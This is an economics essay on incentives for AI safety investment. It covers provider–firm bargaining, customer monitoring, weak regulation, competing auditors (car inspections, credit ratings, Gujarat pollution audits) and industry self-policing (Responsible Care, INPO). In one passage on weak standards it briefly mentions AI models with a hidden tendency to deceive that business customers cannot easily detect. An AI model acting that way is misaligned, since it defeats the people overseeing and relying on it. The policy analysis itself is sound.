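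In the four-firm example, the provider's reluctance wastes money but doesn't affect safety, because the firms make up the difference and still reach 20 batches. With enough customers or cheap enough data, the provider would do all the safety training itself, so its choice would determine how safe the products are. Its fees would still capture only part of each firm's gain, but that gain would include profit taken from rivals. With four firms, γ = 0.5 and an even split, these two effects cancel out, and the provider buys the amount that maximises industry profit.

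### Several providers

The paper's appendix sketches what happens if firms can choose between providers. A firm that can threaten to switch pays a lower fee, but Tsoy argues that neither side changes its safety investment. The threat raises what the firm would get without a deal with its current provider, and this amount doesn't depend on how much safety data that provider buys. The argument requires some switching cost, since providers would otherwise cut their fees until they made nothing and left the market.

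This conclusion seems to overlook that, in the main model, a provider invests more when it serves more firms. If two providers split four firms evenly, each provider's data benefits half as many customers as a single provider's would. The products could then become less safe if the providers do all the training, but they would stay equally safe if firms supplement that training themselves.

Open models also give a firm more bargaining power. A firm that actually used one would generally have less safety data, because no provider would add data to the firm's own.

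Shifting liability for some of the accidents from the firms to the provider changes little, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees and total safety investment stays the same. Adding liability without reducing existing liability usually raises investment, provided that safety training can prevent most of the accidents the new liability covers.

### What happens if the firms can't see the provider's work

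The firms in this model know how much safety data the provider has bought, so they can reward it through the fee. If they couldn't see it, the fee would be the same whether or not the provider had bought any. The provider would then buy none in a single round of bargaining, however fiercely the firms competed. Repeat business could restore some of the incentive through reputation.

Tsoy also considers only frequent, minor failures, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The rate of these minor failures falls predictably with more training data. The paper contains no data from real markets, and its results assume that access to AI never lets one firm drive the others out of business.

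### When customers can't prove carelessness

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, study a single supplier whose customers can't easily prove that it was careless. Their main variables are:

- t, *auditability*, or how easily others can check the supplier's system. Customers buy only if t reaches a fixed minimum.
- e, *mitigation*, the work that actually prevents harm. It lowers the probability of harm from θ to θ − e.
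- m, the monitoring a customer does after adopting the system.
- s, the cost of switching to another supplier.
- κ, the customer's loss if harm occurs.
- δ, the share of that loss the customer could recover with good evidence if switching were free.

The chance of getting usable evidence is 1 − exp(−t − m) in the paper's worked example. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less leverage even with good evidence, so it recovers only δ/(1 + s) of its loss. An extra unit of monitoring costs the customer m, and it raises the expected recovery by

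κ(θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × exp(−t − m).

The customer monitors until the benefit of more evidence equals the cost of getting it. Higher switching costs make evidence less valuable, so the customer stops sooner. It monitors for longer when it would lose more from harm, because evidence is then more valuable.

The supplier chooses t and e with this in mind. It provides exactly the minimum auditability, because going further would cost money, win no extra customers and create evidence that a regulator could use to fine it. Mitigation wins no customers either, and its only benefit to the supplier is lower expected fines. If customers and regulators rarely obtain evidence, expected fines are already low and the supplier does little. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*. A purchasing department that asks for a safety report and a completed questionnaire will get both, even from a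 supplier that has done little to prevent harm.

The worked example sets θ at 0.6, the minimum for auditability at 0.2 and most other values at 1. The two rows with κ = 1 are the paper's results, and the others come from the same equations:

| Customer's loss (κ) | Switching cost (s) | Monitoring (m) | Mitigation (e) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0.18 | 42% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
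| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 31% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 18% |

Easier switching and larger potential losses both make a business customer better at monitoring its AI supplier, and each strengthens the effect of the other. A hospital that could suffer badly from a faulty system and could replace its supplier within a month is a much better monitor than a shop that would lose little and could not easily switch.

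Independent audits protect even customers who are locked in. In this example, an auditor that raises the supplier's exposure to fines by 0.42 brings the probability of harm to zero at any switching cost. Customers then stop monitoring because there is nothing left to find. This requires that the auditor can get evidence without the supplier's cooperation and that somebody acts on its findings.

Customers in the model can see how much mitigation the supplier does but cannot prove it. This gives the supplier a small extra reason to take care, because customers monitor less when they see more mitigation. If mitigation were completely hidden, that reason would disappear. With κ and s both at 1, the probability of harm would then rise from 27% to about 33%, even though customers would monitor slightly more.

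The model has only one supplier, so it represents competition only by how easily customers can switch. A low share of careful developers (μ) could have much the same effect as a high switching cost, since a customer gains little by threatening to move to a supplier that is probably just as careless. Burnat and Davidson present their numbers as an illustration, and nobody has yet tested the model's predictions.

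### Harm that falls on outsiders

In the first row of the table, the customer loses nothing when harm occurs. It doesn't monitor the supplier, whose only remaining reason to take care is the risk of a fine. Many of the most serious dangers of AI could fit this case. For example, a travel agency cares whether its chatbot gives bad advice about refunds, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a power station.

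Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this objection in general terms. Each company that deploys AI decides how much to spend on checking its systems, and bears a fraction ϑ of the harm they do to society. It keeps checking until

cost of a little more checking = ϑ × harm to everyone that the extra checking prevents.

A company that bears almost none of the harm (ϑ close to zero) does almost no checking. If the cost of each further check rises in proportion to the number already done, and each check prevents the same amount of harm, a company that bears a tenth of the harm does a tenth of the checking that would be best for society.

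The same problem appears in the travel agency example, where each agency would want two batches of safety data instead of 20 if the agencies bore only 1% of the accident costs. Competition makes the savings from preventing accidents more valuable to each firm, but a firm saves nothing by preventing an accident it would not pay for. A company can also rationally choose not to check. Catalini and colleagues describe an "economic blind spot", in which checking is possible but costs more than the company itself stands to lose from a failure.

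Catalini and colleagues also expect cheap, unchecked AI services to crowd out carefully checked ones through Akerlof's lemons problem. They expect companies to hire expert checkers mainly where failure is expensive for whoever deploys the system, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

Liability law and compulsory insurance could raise ϑ in other industries and give customers a reason to monitor their suppliers. These measures work less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it and its insurers have. Catalini and colleagues accept that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic effects of the most advanced systems.

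### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

A government could instead set a minimum safety standard for the businesses that sell AI products to the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that such a standard can make the products less safe if it is too low and doesn't apply to the developer of the underlying model.

In the paper's model, a developer invests in performance and safety, and a specialist company then improves the system for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. In the basic example, they split it equally, and without regulation each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5.

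Suppose the government requires the finished product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever it starts with. By contributing nothing to safety, the developer saves more in costs than it loses in revenue, while the specialist does all the work and stops at the legal minimum. Solving the example for different rules gives:

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Total safety | Developer's gain from safety | Specialist's gain from safety |
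|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.3 and product 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The first rule backfires at any level between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer earns more by investing as before. Above it, the law requires more safety than the market provided.

Both companies prefer the last rule to no regulation at all. Each would do more safety work in exchange for more from the other, but without the rule the specialist would break that bargain once the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their model, some weak rules backfire whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation.

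In Tsoy's model, by contrast, minimum standards for the provider or the firms never reduce safety investment, though very strict ones can drive companies away from AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition or bargaining directly. The bargaining explanation is not fully convincing, because Laufer and colleagues also let the two companies negotiate their revenue shares, and some weak rules still backfired. Laufer and colleagues leave open whether competition between specialists would change their result.

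The cost assumptions probably matter more. In Laufer and colleagues' example, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts its own work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A weak rule protects the developer from part of that loss. In Tsoy's model, a firm that does its own safety training buys data until it reaches its preferred total, so it already makes up for any cut by the provider, and a standard below that total changes nothing. Which model fits better depends on whether business customers can repair a carelessly trained AI model. They may be able to fix bad refund advice, but they would find it much harder to detect and remove a hidden tendency to deceive.

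Both papers also assume that the government can measure safety and punish every breach, which it can't do if it sees only documents.

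## Auditors who compete for clients

A government that can't measure AI developers' diligence can require them to hire private auditors. Many industries already work this way, and the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must then report honestly on a customer it wants to keep and could lose to a more lenient auditor.

### Why more auditors can mean laxer audits

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has skipped most of its safety tests. If the auditor reports this, the client leaves with probability ℓ. If the auditor passes the client anyway, there is a chance d that someone exposes the false report, and the auditor then loses all m of its clients. When every client is worth the same, a false report pays if

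ℓ > d × m.

If an auditor has 20 clients and a 1% chance of exposure, a false report is profitable only if an honest one would drive the client away more than 20% of the time. A sole auditor is unlikely to lose clients this way, since they need an audit and can't get one elsewhere. If four auditors share the same 20 clients equally, the threshold for each falls to 5%, and an unhappy client is more likely to leave because three other auditors would take it.

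Competition could also encourage honesty. Rival auditors might expose one another's false reports. With four auditors and ℓ at 50%, however, exposure would have to become ten times as likely to keep them honest. Clients might also prefer a strict auditor because its approval impresses their own customers more.

### Car inspections in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't undercut one another. Most drivers want a pass, and garages want drivers to come back for repairs, which are worth far more than the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

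Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, each extra rival leads a garage to pass roughly one more in every 100 cars that should fail. The first rival had the largest effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth.

Areas with many garages could differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition shouldn't matter. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Extra rivals also had no clear effect on how leniently garages tested luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

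A change in the test rules gives the most useful comparison. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's computer memory, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after more driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier can pass with two unfinished checks, while newer cars are allowed only one, which makes cheating harder on the newer cars. An extra rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The stricter limit seems to have protected the results from competition, even though drivers still chose and paid the garage.

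Garages in their first year responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established garages did. They needed customers and couldn't attract them with low prices. With no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones.

Crowding among local garages probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed an older kind of test passed fraudulently. If fraud is similarly common with the newer test, closing a few garages would do little to stop it.

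### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower pays the rating agency, and investors read the rating for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Fitch's average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in one group of transport industries it rose only from 12% to 15%.

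The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances, the figure fell to one in nine and the evidence was weaker.

Ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one analysis, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ratings when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. This is worse than general inflation because investors can correct for ratings that they know are all one step too high, but they can't recover a distinction between good and bad borrowers that the ratings no longer show.

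Borrowers couldn't escape a harsh rating by dropping the agency, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all US public corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays. Becker and Milbourn therefore favour Klein and Leffler's explanation that competition left the agencies with less future profit to protect. Defaults are rare and often happen years after a rating, so an auditor checking for rare AI disasters would face much the same incentives.

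Fitch might, however, have grown fastest where ratings were going to change anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth in an industry and that industry's borrowing or profits, and company accounts predicted defaults at least as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere. But the causal question is still debated. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined it by comparing the view that competition inflates ratings with the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations.

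Competition has had mixed effects on ratings of government debt. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, so the older agencies don't always match a newcomer's leniency. Regulatory pressure also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

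### A newcomer with stricter standards

In insurance, a new rating agency attracted customers by applying stricter standards. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) examines what happened when S&P began rating US property and liability insurers in the late 1980s. A.M. Best had dominated that market for decades.

A sole agency has reason to use broad grades, which lets a competitor attract clients by offering a stricter one. Suppose the sole agency gives the same grade to insurers whose yearly risk of failure ranges from 0.1% to 0.5%. Customers who see only the grade would estimate each insurer's risk at about 0.3%. An insurer at 0.1% would therefore pay a second agency that gives its top grade only to insurers below 0.2%.

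Doherty and colleagues estimated from insurers' public accounts that, from 1989 to 1998, those that asked S&P for a rating were on average 56% less likely to fail within a year than those that A.M. Best rated. Yet the two agencies gave about the same average rating, which suggests that S&P demanded more for each grade. When both agencies rated the same insurer, they agreed 58% of the time. S&P gave the lower rating 38% of the time, and A.M. Best did so 4% of the time. After correcting for insurers' choice of whether to approach S&P, Doherty and colleagues estimated that its standards were 0.43 of a grade stricter than A.M. Best's.

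A.M. Best's ratings soon became more informative too. In 1992 the company split two of its grades into finer ones and set higher standards for the new upper grades. The timing is consistent with a response to competition but doesn't prove that competition caused the change.

Doherty and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from the Fitch result. Insurance went from one rating agency to two, while corporate bonds went from two to three. Bond issuers commonly need two good ratings, which helps the established agencies keep their business, while most insurers had only one rating before S&P arrived. Their study also measured how finely agencies grade, not how much work they put into each grade, which competition may separately reduce. Both effects could occur in the same market.

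The customers of the rated companies probably matter as well. Insurers that sold mainly to businesses were more likely to buy an S&P rating than insurers that sold home and car insurance, whose customers have more protection from state guarantee funds. A business that would lose money if its insurer failed had reason to value a strict rating. Drivers in New York, by contrast, gained nothing from a strict emissions test, because a pass from a lenient garage was just as good.

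Even a strict private rater can't make companies reduce their risk if they are willing to accept a low rating. Basten and Kartasheva (2025) find that A.M. Best assesses insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more stringently than US regulators do. Its ratings led some insurers to manage that risk better, but many others accepted a downgrade and became riskier.

### Changing who hires, pays and checks the auditor

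The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit. Plants normally hire and pay their own auditors. On paper, a plant could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably reported readings they had not taken.

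*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed the audit system at about half of 473 plants and left it unchanged at the rest. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, with the more accurate half earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

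Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had reason to, because Gujarat's regulator already imposed its harshest penalties on the worst polluters once it had evidence against them.

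Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. Most of the problem seems to have been hidden action, which better incentives can change quickly.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying auditors for accuracy helped further in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, auditors who are paid a higher fee can still take bribes. Without random assignment, auditors who want to be rehired still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if their work is checked. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

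The experiment kept many auditors but stopped them from competing for the plants' approval, so it also did not test whether having fewer auditors would have helped.

### Paying private AI regulators

Under a proposal called *regulatory markets*, governments would set safety targets for AI and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to use one of them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of such a market to examine how the government should pay the regulators. The model uses no data from real markets.

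Each regulator chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. In the main example, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality one never does. Being high-quality costs a regulator 1 unit of profit. The companies race in pairs, and an unsafe company moves faster but risks a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company makes it slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator. Over time, companies and regulators copy their most successful peers.

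The government can't tell directly which regulators are good, so a flat payment to all of them changes nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. A *bounty* pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
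|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because high-quality regulators lead companies to behave safely, which leaves no unsafe companies to catch. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, since a regulator that faces only safe companies loses 1 whatever the bounty is. In the long run, almost all regulators choose to be low-quality, and companies act as if there were no regulation.

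The vigilant incentive rewards a regulator for deterring companies. In the bottom row of the table, a regulator earns 0.2 for good work and nothing for bad work, because the government takes back the payment if the work is bad. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good work, which is 1 here.

This scheme has a weakness when most companies are careful by nature. In the top row, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, because there is no carelessness to miss. A high share of careful developers (μ) therefore encourages regulators to cut costs, and careless companies can then spread again, so some regulators in the model remain low-quality at any given time.

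A reputation for exposing failures can act as a bounty too. If an AI evaluator wins trust and work mainly by publishing damaging findings, it gains little from an audit that kept a developer careful. Bova and colleagues would rather base reputations on truthfulness, which is sensible, but truthfulness is harder for outsiders to judge.

The model makes two generous assumptions. The government always discovers what a bad regulator missed, and companies can't choose a lenient regulator. Suppose instead that the government discovers a miss with probability v, and that companies pay lenient regulators an extra f. For companies that are safe only under a good regulator, good work then pays if the government's payment exceeds

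(1 + f) / v.

If f is 0.5 and v is 0.25, the payment must exceed 6 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues recognise both problems. They say the government needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies, and they expect companies to pay more for favourable evaluations if the market sets the fees.

Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government agency that catches unsafe companies 60% of the time. The agency prevents more unsafe behaviour, but it slows companies even when their risks are worth taking, whereas private regulators stop investing where they can't deter anyone. They count this as a major advantage of the market, but accept that over-regulation is no longer an important concern when AI could do enough harm to outsiders. Their case for a market over an agency is therefore weaker for the most dangerous systems.

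### Choosing and paying auditors of frontier AI

The companies that signed the White House Accord are to hire their own auditors by the end of December 2026, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for staff who move between AI companies and auditors. These rules would help, but Gujarat's old system had safeguards too, and they did little while plants chose and paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues' call to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors may therefore matter more.

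Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could set the fees and assign the auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI developer in depth, and a developer may object to one that has just worked for a rival, so assignments would be far from random. But a developer could no longer sack an auditor for an unfavourable report, which would remove much of the pressure on auditors to please the developers they examine.

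Someone would also have to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This overseer could have a second team repeat a random fifth of the safety tests on the same version of a model. Other parts of an audit, such as judging whether managers ignored a warning, are harder to repeat. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the overseer could plant a known flaw in a set of test records and see whether the auditor finds it.

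An honest auditor without enough access is still a low-quality regulator in Bova and colleagues' sense. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how companies use computing power, and management decisions. Of their four levels of assurance, the first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

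These levels could let a careful developer stand out by paying for a closer examination, much as strong insurers did by going to S&P. This would work best with customers who would lose heavily if an AI system failed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would increase demand for audits. But a level of assurance only describes how closely the auditor looked, so customers would also need to know what the auditor found. A careless developer might accept the lowest level and carry on, like the insurers that accepted downgrades. Where the danger falls on outsiders, a compulsory minimum level would be safer than relying on customers.

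Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. The New York results suggest that new auditors will be under the most pressure to be lenient if they have to win clients from established rivals, so the body that checks auditors should scrutinize newcomers most closely. Keeping a single auditor would also have drawbacks, since nobody could compare its judgments with another's. A.M. Best refined its grades only after S&P arrived. Governments would do better to take the choice of auditor away from developers before encouraging more auditors to enter.

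## Companies that policed one another: chemical makers and nuclear utilities

A developer's rivals could make good inspectors if they had a reason to inspect, because they know what careful testing looks like and, unlike a hired auditor, don't depend on the developer for fees. Two older industries tried to police themselves after serious accidents. US chemical makers adopted a common code of conduct, and US nuclear utilities sent inspectors into one another's power stations.

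### When a firm gains from inspecting a rival

In this invented example, a firm can pay h to inspect a rival, which is careless with probability 1 − μ. The inspection exposes a careless rival with probability q. The rival's customers, worth G in total, then leave and divide equally among the other N − 1 firms. Inspecting pays if

(1 − μ) × q × G / (N − 1) > h.

Suppose μ is 0.6, q is 0.5, G is 60 and h is 5. With three firms, the expected gain before the cost of inspecting is 6, so a firm will inspect. With five firms, the gain is only 3, so no firm will. The inspecting firm still pays the whole cost, but it now shares the customers with three other firms instead of one.

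Firms also stop inspecting one another when most of them are careful. With three firms and μ at 0.8, the expected gain from inspecting falls to 3, because an inspector would usually find nothing wrong. Rivals then won't catch a careless firm until they become more suspicious. Inspection stops when μ is above about 0.67 with three firms and 0.33 with five.

Firms have a second reason to inspect if they all suffer when one of them has an accident. Suppose exposing a careless rival also saves every other firm an expected loss of 20, perhaps from new regulation or lost public trust. The gain in the five-firm market rises from 3 to 7, which is enough to pay for an inspection.

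| Number of firms | Expected gain from customers alone | Expected gain if exposure also averts a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

As the number of firms grows, each gains less from new customers but still loses as much from a rival's accident. Shared blame can therefore support peer monitoring even in a crowded market.

Each firm would still prefer that someone else pay for the inspection. If the four other firms in the five-firm market split the cost, each would pay 1.25, and the customers alone would make inspection worthwhile for them. This is a good argument for a joint inspection body.

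Exposing a rival can also hurt the firms that do it. If the scandal makes customers distrust the whole industry and costs each remaining firm 10, the gain in the original three-firm market falls from 6 to 4, and a firm that suspects its rival is better off not investigating. The firms could privately get the rival to fix the problem, but then they would win none of its customers.

### Who joined Responsible Care

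In 1984, a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports that other chemical companies' shares also fell. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable view of the industry dropped from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant.

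The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies should work on but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

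King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that about 1,500 firms reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by how poisonous each chemical was and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business.

Large companies, companies that made mostly chemicals, and companies with well-known names were more likely to belong to the programme. The researchers judged how well known a company was by asking business students which names they recognised. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so they had a reason to support the programme even if others contributed nothing.

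But members also polluted more than comparable non-members, and they tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. This is a form of adverse selection, in which bad firms join a group to benefit from its good name. After an accident, membership could help a company claim that it had followed accepted practice, which outsiders couldn't easily check. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because a shared code hides differences that might otherwise show outsiders which firms are careful.

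The selection didn't get worse over time, however. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Unlike Akerlof's used-car market, which shrinks as good sellers leave, Responsible Care kept its leading companies, probably because they would have suffered most if it had collapsed.

### What members did about pollution and accidents

Members cleaned up more slowly than other companies in King and Lenox's main comparison. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, so there is only weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, and even less that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990, but members kept improving at about their old pace.

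One possible flaw is that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using more years of data and a different method of adjusting for who joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this would put a member roughly four years behind.

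In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, or 69%. An alternative method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The benefit may also have faded. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010, either because the programme achieved most of its gains early or because other companies caught up.

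If both results are right, a likely explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers, stops its production and damages the industry's reputation, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The programme seems to have worked better where companies already had their own reasons to take care. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who police their fishing ground lose their catch if the policing fails, whereas chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve through public relations without improving the plants.

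### Peer review, expulsion and outside certification

In the mid-1990s, the association began offering members a review by a team that included managers from other chemical companies and someone from the local community. This was peer monitoring, but it was shallow. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the team checked whether a company had a documented plan for, say, a chemical spill during transport, but did not judge whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. The review was optional, and about half of the members had gone through one by July 2000.

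The association also put more pressure on slow members. From 1996 it gave their names to a board committee, and some companies reportedly resigned rather than do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and share the ranking with them.

Expulsion may have a stronger effect on who joins. Lenox describes a study with Nash, published in 2003, that compared four trade association programmes covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. Four programmes that also differed in other ways are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, but the pattern fits the theory that a careless firm gains little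 by joining a group that will soon publicly expel it.

The chemical distributors, who store and deliver what the manufacturers make, went furthest. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to have their written policies checked. When it began to require on-site audits by an outside firm in 1998, it expelled nine more. It wouldn't publish their names, which presumably weakened the deterrent.

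Distributors were stricter because their suppliers were watching them. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled chemicals, and many distributors were tired of a separate audit from every supplier. Some manufacturers thought even the association's audits were too superficial, and a group of 18 paid for a closer inspection that looked at, for example, how a distributor's staff actually unloaded trucks. A manufacturer could also stop doing business with a careless distributor, a penalty that a trade association can't impose on its members. Monitoring along the supply chain worked better here than monitoring between rivals, much as it did when business customers could threaten to leave a careless AI supplier.

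Responsible Care eventually became stricter too. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's criticism by saying a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member had to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

Third-party certification had no measurable effect, although it looks like the reform that critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible change in emissions due to certification at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

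The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and a company could have one while still polluting heavily. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), so a certificate may have had little left to add. An AI developer could pass a similar audit by showing that it has a process for deciding which safety tests to run, even if it runs very few.

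### Inspectors from other power stations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every US utility that owned a reactor, since another accident anywhere might have ended public tolerance of nuclear power. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, regularly visit each plant, watch how people work, and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about its problems and could suffer from its mistakes. The ratings also affect what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurer, which gives it a financial reason to improve.

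In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and, drawing on Rees, identify three differences that might explain INPO's success. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited economic competition between them. INPO also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them.

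INPO rarely needed to involve the NRC. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had given the NRC its assessment of a plant only twice, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment. Chemical companies also faced regulators, but their association had no comparable practice of reporting laggards to them.

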